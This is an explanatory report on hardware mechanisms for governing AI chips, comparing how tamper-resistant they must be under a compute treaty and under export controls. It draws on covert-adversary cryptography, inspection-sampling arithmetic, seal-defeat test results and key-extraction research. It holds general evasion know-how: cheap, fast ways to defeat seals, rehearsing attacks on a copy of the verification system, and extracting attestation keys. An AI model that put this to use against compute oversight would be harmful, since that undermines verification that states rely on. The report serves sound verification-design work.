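# How secure AI chip controls must be among treaty partners and against unwilling buyers

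## AI chips, built-in controls and the two settings

AI chips are processors designed for the massively parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are made by the American company Nvidia, whose H100 and H200 are standard in large data centres. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful chips. Researchers are also working on hardware mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report on its use or limit it. These could help a state prove to other states that it is keeping an agreement, or restrict a buyer who has made no such agreement. Much of the engineering is the same for both uses, and reports often treat them together, but the chip's holder is in a very different position in each.

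### Why governments regulate chips

The usual case for regulating hardware starts with how chips differ from the other inputs to an AI model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, while a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies critical machinery. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them should leave nearly everyone else unaffected. The amount of computation (or "compute") in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled each year for a decade, and frontier developers may use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.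 An operation of that size is hard to run without chips from this one supply chain.

The argument weakens as more suppliers appear, because a hardware mechanism governs only the chips that carry it. China is building its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He favours tight controls, which gives him an interest in that conclusion.

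### What the mechanisms do

Most of the proposals rely on attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. The chip signs with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and is unaltered. Google already uses on-chip functions to check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

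Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that rules about the quantity of computation can be applied. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required American developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and pass 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

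A meter on one chip cannot show whether its work was part of a large training run or many small jobs. To tell the difference, a verifier needs to know which chips were working together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could confirm how a cluster is put together and, if a government wanted, limit how many chips can join.

Location reporting gives evidence of where a chip is. In a common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. An owner could use this to show cheaply that its chips have not gone to a forbidden country.

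An operating licence is a renewable digital permission without which a chip stops or slows down. CNAS proposes a dedicated security module on the chip that checks for a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, like a software subscription.

Off-switches disable a chip on command. A chip with an off-switch keeps running until an instruction arrives, whereas a licence expires unless somebody extends it. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivation as a possible response when location reporting places a chip in a country under export controls.

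### Verification and enforcement

Attestation, metering and location reporting are used for verification, in which one party (the verifier) establishes whether another (the prover) is keeping a rule. A good design lets the prover demonstrate one fact, such as the size of a training run, without handing over its code or data. CNAS would do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose reports the verifier can rely on without seeing the prover's work.

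Licences and off-switches are tools for enforcement, which means stopping or punishing a breach. Hardware does this by preventing the chip from working. Courts, customs officers and sanctions can also enforce a rule, and an agreement might leave enforcement entirely to them and use the chip only for reporting.

The distinction between reporting and enforcement matters because the two fail differently. If a reporting mechanism stops reporting, the verifier learns that something is wrong and can ask questions; the dangerous failure is a false report that looks true. If an enforcement mechanism fails, the holder has a working chip whether or not anyone detects the failure. CNAS combines the two functions when it suggests withholding an operating licence from a user who refuses a legally required check, but a verifier with other ways to respond does not need enforcement built into the chip.

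Much of the necessary technology already exists. CNAS found many of the features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, where they are used for tasks such as keeping unauthorised applications off iPhones. But the commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate protection in 18 months to four years, depending on what counts as adequate.

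### The same 100,000 chips, twice

A state with 100,000 H100s might have signed a treaty that forbids any training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations. This state is a treaty party, meaning it has agreed to a rule and to having its compliance checked. The company that runs the data centre may have objected, but its government consented and can bind it.

A state that signs the treaty gives inspectors from the other parties, or from an international body, access to its declared sites, where they can count and examine the chips as often as the treaty allows. Inspectors who visit quarterly would come too late to prevent a 29-day training run, but they might still find out about it.

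A state that cheats on the treaty risks losing, above all, the agreement itself. It presumably signed because it wanted the others to hold back too. O'Gara and colleagues describe how each side, once it suspects its competitors of breaking the rules, fears that complying will leave it behind and speeds up. A state caught cheating can expect that race to resume, on top of whatever penalties the treaty provides.

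In the second setting, the same chips belong to a firm that obtained them through middlemen, in violation of an export ban. Such smuggling does happen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has admitted to the US Senate that smugglers moved some of the company's chips, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). 100,000 chips would be an enormous number to smuggle, but the number is kept fixed so that only the holder changes.

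This firm is an unwilling buyer, meaning a holder of chips subject to a restriction that it did not agree to and wants to escape. The exporting government wrote the rule, and the original seller had to obey it. The exporting government has no right to send inspectors to the firm's premises without permission from the firm's own government, which may well regard the ban as a hostile act.

This firm also has less to lose than the state if it is caught. It was already breaking the export rule when the chips arrived, so tampering with them adds little to the offence. It may lose later shipments, technical support or business with American companies, which would be serious for a firm with large interests abroad. But it would still have the 100,000 chips, and they would keep working unless a built-in control disabled them.

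Many real chip holders would fall between the two settings. A Chinese company that buys H200s under an American licence accepts the conditions because it has no other lawful way to get the chips, and it could lose future licences if it broke them. China as a state could be in both settings, since it is the main target of American export controls and an obvious counterpart in any treaty on compute.

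### Where things stand in December 2026

Only the second setting exists today. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to some forty countries and to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, and a rule released on 16 November 2026 extends this requirement to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. No treaty limiting AI compute appears to exist, and the talks that might conceivably lead to one are at an early stage and concern other subjects.

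Those talks began in September 2026, when Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence", promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

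Even the incident channel needs a lot of groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The incidents would probably be something like an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Beijing is willing to keep talking but wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

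The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The Chinese account of the meeting pledged greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials held the separate round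 of the dialogue due that month.

A pledge about military decisions would be hard for outsiders to check, because a human's presence in a chain of command leaves little to inspect. A limit on compute would be easier to check, because it applies to large halls full of hardware that can be counted. Neither the US nor China has proposed one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an international AI safety pact at the Manchester summit in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account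 of reporting by Politico.

### The question

A compute treaty may need a different level of chip security from export controls, so mechanisms designed to stop smugglers may not suit it. This is easy to overlook because export controls are already in force and a treaty is still hypothetical. CNAS suggests that chips that only preserve evidence of tampering could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and that tamper-proofing, a harder goal, would make inspections less necessary. O'Gara and colleagues, however, want protection against skilled and well-funded attackers, potentially including states. Treaty parties are states, and could bring far more money and expertise to defeating the controls than most smugglers.

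Whether a hardware mechanism must be equally hard to break in both settings depends on who might cheat, what tampering would reveal and to whom, and how the other side could respond. If the standard must be the same, a treaty that relies on such mechanisms has to wait for hardware that can resist tampering by a determined state with the chips in its possession. If a lower standard is enough among treaty partners, an agreement could begin sooner and with simpler devices.

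## Covert and open adversaries

Security researchers call anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism an adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an open adversary attacks without caring whether anybody notices. The treaty state and the smuggling firm each own 100,000 of the same chips, and either might want to defeat the controls on them. The state would be a covert adversary, because it could lose the agreement if its tampering were discovered. The firm would be an open adversary, because it can ruin one chip after another in a locked warehouse without anyone who could penalize it finding out.

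### Where the idea comes from

*Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, introduced the covert adversary in 2007, and a fuller version followed in 2010. The paper is about secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography in which parties who distrust one another compute a result from their combined private data without revealing it. For example, bidders in an electronic auction may want to learn who won without showing their bids.

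Cryptographers mostly worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed procedure but studies the messages it receives for anything it was not meant to learn. A malicious adversary may do anything. Procedures that withstand only semi-honest adversaries are fast but give weak protection, while those that withstand malicious ones were usually too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall in between, because they would cheat if they could get away with it but would not risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation of being caught.

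Against a covert adversary, the guarantee is only a minimum probability that the honest parties will detect any successful cheating. This minimum, called the deterrence factor ε, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The cheat may still learn secrets or corrupt the result.

Such a guarantee can require little extra computation. In Aumann and Lindell's main example, two parties want a joint result, and one prepares an encrypted version of the calculation for the other to run. Because a dishonest preparer could send a different calculation, the preparer must send two copies, and the recipient picks one at random to inspect. If one copy has been altered, the recipient has an even chance of opening it, so the deterrence factor is one half. With ten copies, of which the recipient opens nine, it rises to nine tenths. In its simplest form, the two-copy procedure takes only about twice the work of one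 that relies on both parties to follow the rules.

The factor applies only when a party cheats. If a party cheats in one run out of 100, no procedure can catch it in half of all runs. The definition also rules out false accusations, except with negligible probability, because otherwise a real cheat could blame a fault in the procedure. The basic definition may treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, even though computers sometimes crash. Aumann and Lindell reply that an honest party can save its work and resume. A crash that destroys the records at the critical moment would be highly suspicious.

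This definition does not require the attacker to be cautious. An attacker who does not mind exposure faces the same probability of detection but ignores it. An inspection regime that works against one chip holder can therefore be useless against another.

### When cheating does not pay

Aumann and Lindell leave the size of the deterrence factor to be tuned to the circumstances. For a treaty, the required size depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. Suppose that a state gains G if it tampers with its chips and nobody finds out, and loses C if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain is (1 − p)G and its expected loss is pC. Cheating does not pay when

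pC > (1 − p)G.

The loss C must be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain G, where p is the chance of detection. If p is 50%, the loss only has to exceed the gain, but if p is 10%, it has to be more than nine times the gain.

This assumes that a state loses its gain if the others catch it, which may be too optimistic. If a forbidden training run ends before the next inspection, the state keeps the resulting model. It then gains G whether or not it is caught, and the condition becomes pC > G. Aumann and Lindell faced a similar problem and gave three versions of their definition. In the strictest, a cheat that the others detect learns nothing. In the middle version, it may already have everyone's secrets when they detect it. The weakest also lets a cheat see the stakes before deciding whether to act, so it can wait until cheating is most profitable. A treaty party can do the same, because the value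 of a secret training run will change with the state of the competition.

Governments cannot quantify G and C, and whether a state is deterred depends on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The inequality is still useful for comparing cases. For instance, a large penalty can make up for a modest chance of detection, but no penalty can deter a state that has no chance of being caught.

### Inspecting 300 chips out of 100,000

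Suppose that the treaty state alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and that inspectors choose 300 at random and examine them for tampering. Each chosen chip has a 1% chance of being altered, so the chance of missing all 1,000 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, and the chance of detection is about 95%. If the inspectors recognise tampering on only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of missing it rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, and the chance of detection is still about 78%. How often real seals and enclosures reveal tampering is a separate engineering question.

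If only 10 chips are altered, the same inspection has about a 3% chance of finding one. The table gives the smallest loss that would deter the state in each case.

| Altered chips | Tampering recognised | Chance of detection | C must exceed, if detection cancels the gain | C must exceed, if the state keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Always | 95% | 0.05 G | 1.05 G |
| 1,000 | Half the time | 78% | 0.3 G | 1.3 G |
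| 10 | Always | 3% | 33 G | 34 G |
| Any number, no inspections | Never | 0 | No loss is enough | No loss is enough |

The last row assumes no other source of detection, such as an informer or a spy. In Aumann and Lindell's work, its counterpart is a deterrence factor of zero, which imposes no requirement.

G differs between rows, so the row for 10 chips is less alarming than it looks. At the rate assumed earlier, 10 H100s would need nearly 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 would need nearly eight. To complete such a run within a year using only altered chips, a state would have to alter about 8,000. Inspectors who examined 300 chips and recognised half of the altered ones would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of missing them all. Even if they recognised only one altered chip in twenty, they would have a 70% chance of finding one.

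Strictly, the regime has a deterrence factor of only 0.3%, because the guarantee has to hold even for the cheating that is hardest to detect, which is altering a single chip. That is acceptable in a treaty if one altered chip is useless, but not if the chip holds a secret that would let the state forge reports from all the others. The designers of a treaty mechanism therefore have good reason to give every chip its own key and to make sure that a key stolen from one chip can't be used to forge reports from any other.

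Finding very small numbers of altered chips by inspection alone would be expensive, because inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 altered ones. If the traces of alteration last, checking a fresh random sample of 300 chips every quarter would raise the chance of finding at least one of the 10 to 11% after a year and 45% after five years. These figures also assume that the inspectors choose the chips themselves and that the state has declared all its chips, since sampling known data centres cannot detect altered chips in a secret one.

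### One slip against many attempts

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the idea of a covert adversary to a treaty between rival powers. The paper is a 2026 working draft, published partly to invite corrections, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. As a worst case, it assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies and has the world's best hacking capabilities. Cankaya argues that security need not be perfect even against this opponent, because it wants to stay hidden and so loses the first time it is detected, whereas an open attacker can keep trying by any available method.

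Suppose, for illustration, that an open attacker makes 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. It has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be all it needs. Now suppose that a covert attacker succeeds every time but has a 10% chance of being detected at each attempt. If it also has to act 20 times, it has an 88% chance of being detected at least once. A mechanism that detects 10% of attacks would therefore probably catch the covert attacker even if it stopped none of them, whereas stopping 90% of attacks would probably not be enough against the open attacker.

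The defender can also combine several imperfect checks. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the violation escapes all three only one time in eight.

Both calculations assume that each attempt carries its own separate risk, but a capable state could make this less true. Cankaya acknowledges that it could build a replica of the verification system, rehearse in secret and use only the attacks that worked reliably. Using a well-rehearsed attack twenty times may then be hardly riskier than using it once. Cankaya responds that the attacker would still have to get through every layer at once, each time, and make the verifier's equipment produce believable false records, because the verifier would notice if the records stopped.

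This is a reasonable answer, though nobody has yet tested it on a working system. It also depends on safeguards outside the chip. Cankaya expects cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment while it is in use, and does not expect tamper-proofing against a top-tier state to arrive soon, if ever. An alarm may also have an innocent cause, which weakens deterrence unless the parties have agreed on how to investigate it. The argument supports a lower standard for hardware at a site the verifier can watch and visit, but not for hardware in a warehouse at an unknown location.

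### Threat models for AI chips

A 2024 CNAS report brought similar categories into chip policy. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and holds that the defences needed depend on the context. It uses "adversary" in the broad security sense, so a company that dodges a regulation counts as one even if it is not hostile. It also proposes export licences that vary with the destination and the chip's security features. Officials could then rely on the mechanisms in easier settings first and, after substantial testing, in harder ones such as exports of controlled chips to China.

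*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses adversaries in more detail. It is the second of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, an auditable processor that monitors an AI chip inside a protective enclosure. An appendix considers who might attack a FlexHEG in four situations.

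Under domestic oversight, the likely cheater is an AI company hiding from its own government. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper with few enough chips that it could plausibly report them as lost. It might also prefer a software flaw that it could pass off as an accident. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars falsely pass emissions tests. In a data centre, missing or broken hardware would often be a believable excuse. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. A verifier that samples only the chips still present would invite this excuse, so a treaty needs a rule for chips that nobody can present for inspection.

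In treaty verification, the potential cheater is a state. Petrie and Aarne treat it as covert because a state willing to break the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify. A covert state could assign hundreds of specialists to cheating. It might also help design or manufacture the hardware meant to monitor it, and so could plant a subtle weakness in advance. Random inspections and foreign intelligence would still constrain it.

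A conspiracy is more likely to leak when it involves more people. If each of 30 people has a 2% chance of talking, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. A state can choose people who keep secrets for a living. If each of 300 such people has a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 26%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why p can come from leaks as well as inspections, and why a government may keep a secret better than a company.

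Under treaty enforcement, a state may also break its promise about future chip use openly, and the hardware has to hold it to that promise even then. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts searching for flaws and then applying what they find to the state's entire stock of chips. They therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it senses interference. For verification alone, they think it is enough that large-scale tampering would leave evidence.

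In the last situation, the owner of an AI model wants to keep outsiders and rogue employees from stealing it. A single compromised chip could be enough to copy the model, and the theft can't be undone, so random inspection offers little protection.

Of these situations, enforcement against a state that has openly abandoned its treaty comes closest to an export ban, because that state, like a smuggler, wants working chips and no longer minds who knows. But unlike a smuggler starting out, it has already let inspectors in, and the other parties know roughly how many chips it has and where they were.

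In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts adversaries by capability. The lowest tier is companies avoiding costs or reporting rules, the next is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries, and the highest is states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance. For states, the aim is for tampering to leave evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect diversion of nuclear material that it cannot physically prevent.

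Against the most capable attackers, Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence, partly because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state, and a weakness introduced during manufacture is the greater worry. But the recommendation also depends on the state being a signatory, which has something to lose when tampering is discovered. A state that obtains chips in defiance of an export ban may have the same laboratories but no reason to care about leaving traces. Whether the hardware must prevent tampering by itself therefore depends partly on whether its holder fears exposure. If it must, the holder's capability determines how difficult the hardware must be to defeat.

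### Hard cases

A smuggler can be secretive without being a covert adversary. Buyers evade export controls through shell companies (CNAS, 2024), which hide the purchase from the authorities. Once the chips arrive, secrecy also helps the smuggler tamper with them, because the people who might object do not know where to look. Petrie (2025) notes that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips whose location is unknown and whose holders have shielded them, and so proposes a form of operating licence instead.

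The smuggler is thus a covert adversary to customs officers but an open one when attacking the chip. In the inequality, p is the chance that somebody detects the tampering, which is close to zero without inspections. The relevant C is also small, because the chips were already illegal before anybody altered them.

Failed attempts still cost the smuggler money if the chips disable themselves when attacked. But a smuggler with 100,000 chips could destroy 1,000 while looking for a method and have 99% of its stock left, and nobody would be counting the broken ones. The hardware deters the smuggler only if removing the controls costs more than the chips are worth.

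A rogue firm inside a treaty state is the reverse case, because it is covert without having consented. It may have opposed the treaty, but its government can search its premises and prosecute its managers, so it has every reason to hide. Its incentives also differ from the state's, since it would keep most of the profit from a secret training run while other people would bear most of the damage if the treaty collapsed. A penalty that falls only on the state might therefore not deter the firm, so the treaty would have to oblige governments to punish their own companies. The other parties might also suspect that the government was behind the training run, which is why Cankaya treats a state and its companies as one opponent.

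A Chinese company that buys H200s under an American licence resembles the rogue firm. If someone could check its chips, it would have a reason to hide any tampering, but only as long as it expected further purchases to be worthwhile.

A third difficulty is a treaty party that is preparing to quit. It still counts as covert because it is hiding, but it has less to lose from discovery as its exit approaches. Suppose that it values the agreement equally in each of the next ten years. If discovered today, it would normally lose all ten years of that value. If it already planned to leave in six months, it would lose only one twentieth as much, apart from any penalties.

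Such a state might also benefit from altering a small number of chips, which seemed harmless earlier. Ten altered chips cannot train a large model, but they may be enough to practise an attack that the state will use on all 100,000 once it has left the treaty. If inspectors sampled 300 chips in each of two quarterly inspections, the state would have about a 94% chance of keeping those ten hidden. Random sampling is much better at detecting a large violation in progress than preparations for a later one. What the hardware should do after a state openly leaves is a separate problem.

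### Consent without trust

The argument from covertness is meant to hold even between hostile powers, such as Cankaya's prover and verifier, which each suspect the other of cheating or spying. The case for less security between treaty partners should not rest on trust, since states that trusted each other completely would not need to verify anything.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of imperfect but useful verification, though Petrie and Aarne offer it as one and credit impromptu inspections with making secret violations harder. The convention has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union, a party from the beginning, ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. The Soviet government had consented to the rule but acted as a covert adversary, and it hid its work for years because the treaty gave the other parties so little means of finding it.

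Consent to a rule therefore does not by itself reduce how secure the hardware must be. It helps when it comes with access for inspectors, which raises p, and with benefits that the state would lose by cheating, which raise C. If a state signs a compute treaty but keeps inspectors out of its data centres, the other parties are little more likely to find altered chips there than in the smuggler's warehouse.

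## Tamper-evident, tamper-responding and tamper-proof hardware

Inspectors can find altered chips only if tampering leaves traces. Tamper-evident hardware preserves those traces, tamper-responding hardware reacts to interference, and tamper-proof hardware would ideally keep working as intended whatever anyone does to it. These three grades of protection depend on different conditions outside the device, so a treaty state may need much more or less effort than a smuggler to defeat the same chip.

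### What each grade needs

Tamper-evident hardware preserves traces of interference for an inspector to find. A simple example is a numbered seal across the lid of a server. The seal does not stop anyone from lifting the lid, and it is useful only if someone examines it, compares it with a record from the day it was fitted, and has the authority to act on a mismatch.

Tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects interference. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conductor running through the walls, whose electrical properties change if someone disturbs it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers and abnormal voltages or temperatures. The hardware can respond with nobody present, but its sensors must work and have power, so it needs a battery for when it is unplugged. The response must also finish before the attacker can interrupt it.

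The right response to tampering depends on what the hardware protects. If it guards confidential data, erasing the data and keys is enough. If it limits how the chip may be used, it has to disable the chip permanently, for example by applying a destructive voltage to critical parts.

Tamper-proof hardware would keep working as designed whatever its holder did, so it would need neither an inspector nor a tamper response, but it remains an ideal. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia argue that every security device has several vulnerabilities and that security is always a matter of degree. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where their job was to defeat such devices.

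Some designs both reveal tampering and respond to it. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can control or copy. As Bellemare explains in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), the device regenerates the key each time it powers up, so the key does not have to be stored. If the variations come from the wall of the enclosure, damaging the wall destroys the key, even without a battery. Petrie and Aarne caution that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to counter some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

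A chip that loses its key this way can no longer sign attestations, so a treaty verifier would notice the missing signatures. But the chip may still be able to compute, in which case a smuggler could still use it.

### Why a single scale misleads

The grades do not form a simple scale from weak to strong, so a buyer cannot just choose the strongest available. A seal helps only if someone inspects it, so a mediocre one may be good enough in a data centre that inspectors visit, while even an excellent one is worthless in a smuggler's warehouse.

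A tamper response can make verification harder, because a chip that has disabled itself may look like one of the many that simply break. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send a signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any device that stops. This helps a treaty verifier, but it brings back the need for an inspector.

False alarms also do more harm when the hardware responds automatically, because a self-disabling enclosure destroys the chip, whereas a seal only prompts an investigation. If 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures misfired each year, the owner would lose 100 good chips a year.

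Evidence of tampering may come too late. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheat its benefit. Quarterly inspections are too slow for the 29-day training run on all 100,000 chips, but they could meet this standard for a year-long run on 8,000 altered chips. A treaty could close part of this gap with cameras, which data centres usually have already and inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials.

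### What FIPS 140 certifies

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. Accredited laboratories test products against it. Its four levels differ partly in the physical protection they require.

| Level | Main physical requirement | What the protection relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components | A guarded room |
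| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | Somebody who inspects them |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets if someone opens a cover | Working sensors on the covers |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that detect penetration from any direction and trigger erasure | Working sensors and power |

None of these levels certifies a module as tamper-proof. A certificate shows that a laboratory found the required features, but not what resources an attacker would need to defeat them. According to FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure.

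In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but little is public about their defences, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Researchers did break an older IBM module, through a software flaw that no enclosure could have prevented.

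The standard also has a narrower aim than an export control. Erasing the keys in a bank's module defeats a thief who wants those keys, but a smuggler wants a chip's computing power, so erasing the chip's keys helps only if it cannot run without them.

### The Los Alamos seal tests

Level 2 depends on someone noticing signs of tampering, and tests of seals suggest that inspectors would often miss them. Starting in the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos studied hundreds of seals, from cheap plastic ones to electronic devices. To defeat a seal, a tester had to open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without detection by the usual inspection. The team timed a practised person working alone with low-tech tools.

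Testers defeated every seal design in two studies. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported 132 successful attacks on 94 designs. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average and never much more than two hours. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 designs. It also found that price was a poor guide to quality and that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

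*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) has the most complete figures, covering 393 attacks on 244 seal designs. The table summarises the fastest attack on each design.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

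Learning to carry out an attack proficiently often took much longer than devising it. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Even seals used in nuclear applications could be defeated without high-tech methods.

The evidence for these successes is uneven. The team confirmed only 7% of the 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in informal tests. After a demonstration or briefing, users accepted that a further 52% would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to consult and relied on its own judgement. However, Johnston and Garcia point out that inspectors are unusually alert during tests and that managers often send their best ones, so ordinary inspections may catch fewer attacks.

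Treaty partners most need to know whether better inspection would have found the tampering. Johnston and Garcia judged that about 15% of the 289 attacks left nothing that any method known to them could detect, which implies that closer examination or forensic analysis could expose the other 85%. According to Johnston, 60% of the later set of attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, most often changes in how people install and inspect the seals. Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopted such changes, but a treaty could require them.

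The undetectable 15% are a serious problem for random sampling, which relies on each altered chip giving inspectors a separate chance to detect the tampering. If a state opens every seal by the same undetectable method, inspecting more chips does not help. A treaty therefore needs several kinds of evidence that do not share a weakness, such as seals, cameras and records of power use.

Inspectors who look harder also raise more false alarms. If they wrongly suspect 1% of untouched seals, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Johnston and Garcia consider false alarms tolerable when reliable forensic tests can settle them or the suspect item is cheap enough to discard. AI chips are expensive, so a treaty would need an agreed laboratory test before anyone made an accusation.

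Better seals may be possible. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, noted that few existing seals seemed to have been made with disarmament in mind. His team later built nearly two dozen prototypes of what he calls anti-evidence seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the attacker time to hide it. An anti-evidence seal stores a piece of information from the start and erases it when disturbed, so the attacker would have to restore the missing information. Johnston was describing his own team's inventions, and an inspector still has to check that the information is there.

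### What current AI chips offer

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support confidential computing, which keeps a customer's code and data inside a trusted execution environment so that other software on the machine cannot read or alter them. Petrie and Aarne report that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that this protection withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

Bellemare finds the same exclusion in commercial trusted execution environments generally, and adds that users must also trust the manufacturer. Some phone chips are designed to resist physical attack, but researchers have attacked those too. Bellemare writes for developers of blockchain systems, some of whom deal with the problem by accepting only machines in a cloud company's data centre and trusting the company to guard them.

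This arrangement suits a customer who worries about hackers and trusts the company that runs the building. Under a treaty or an export ban, that company may itself be trying to cheat. Inspectors and cameras can partly replace the trusted guard, but only in a state that has joined the treaty.

In October 2025, academic researchers reported that they could extract attestation keys from recent server processors with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone who holds such a key can sign false reports that look genuine.

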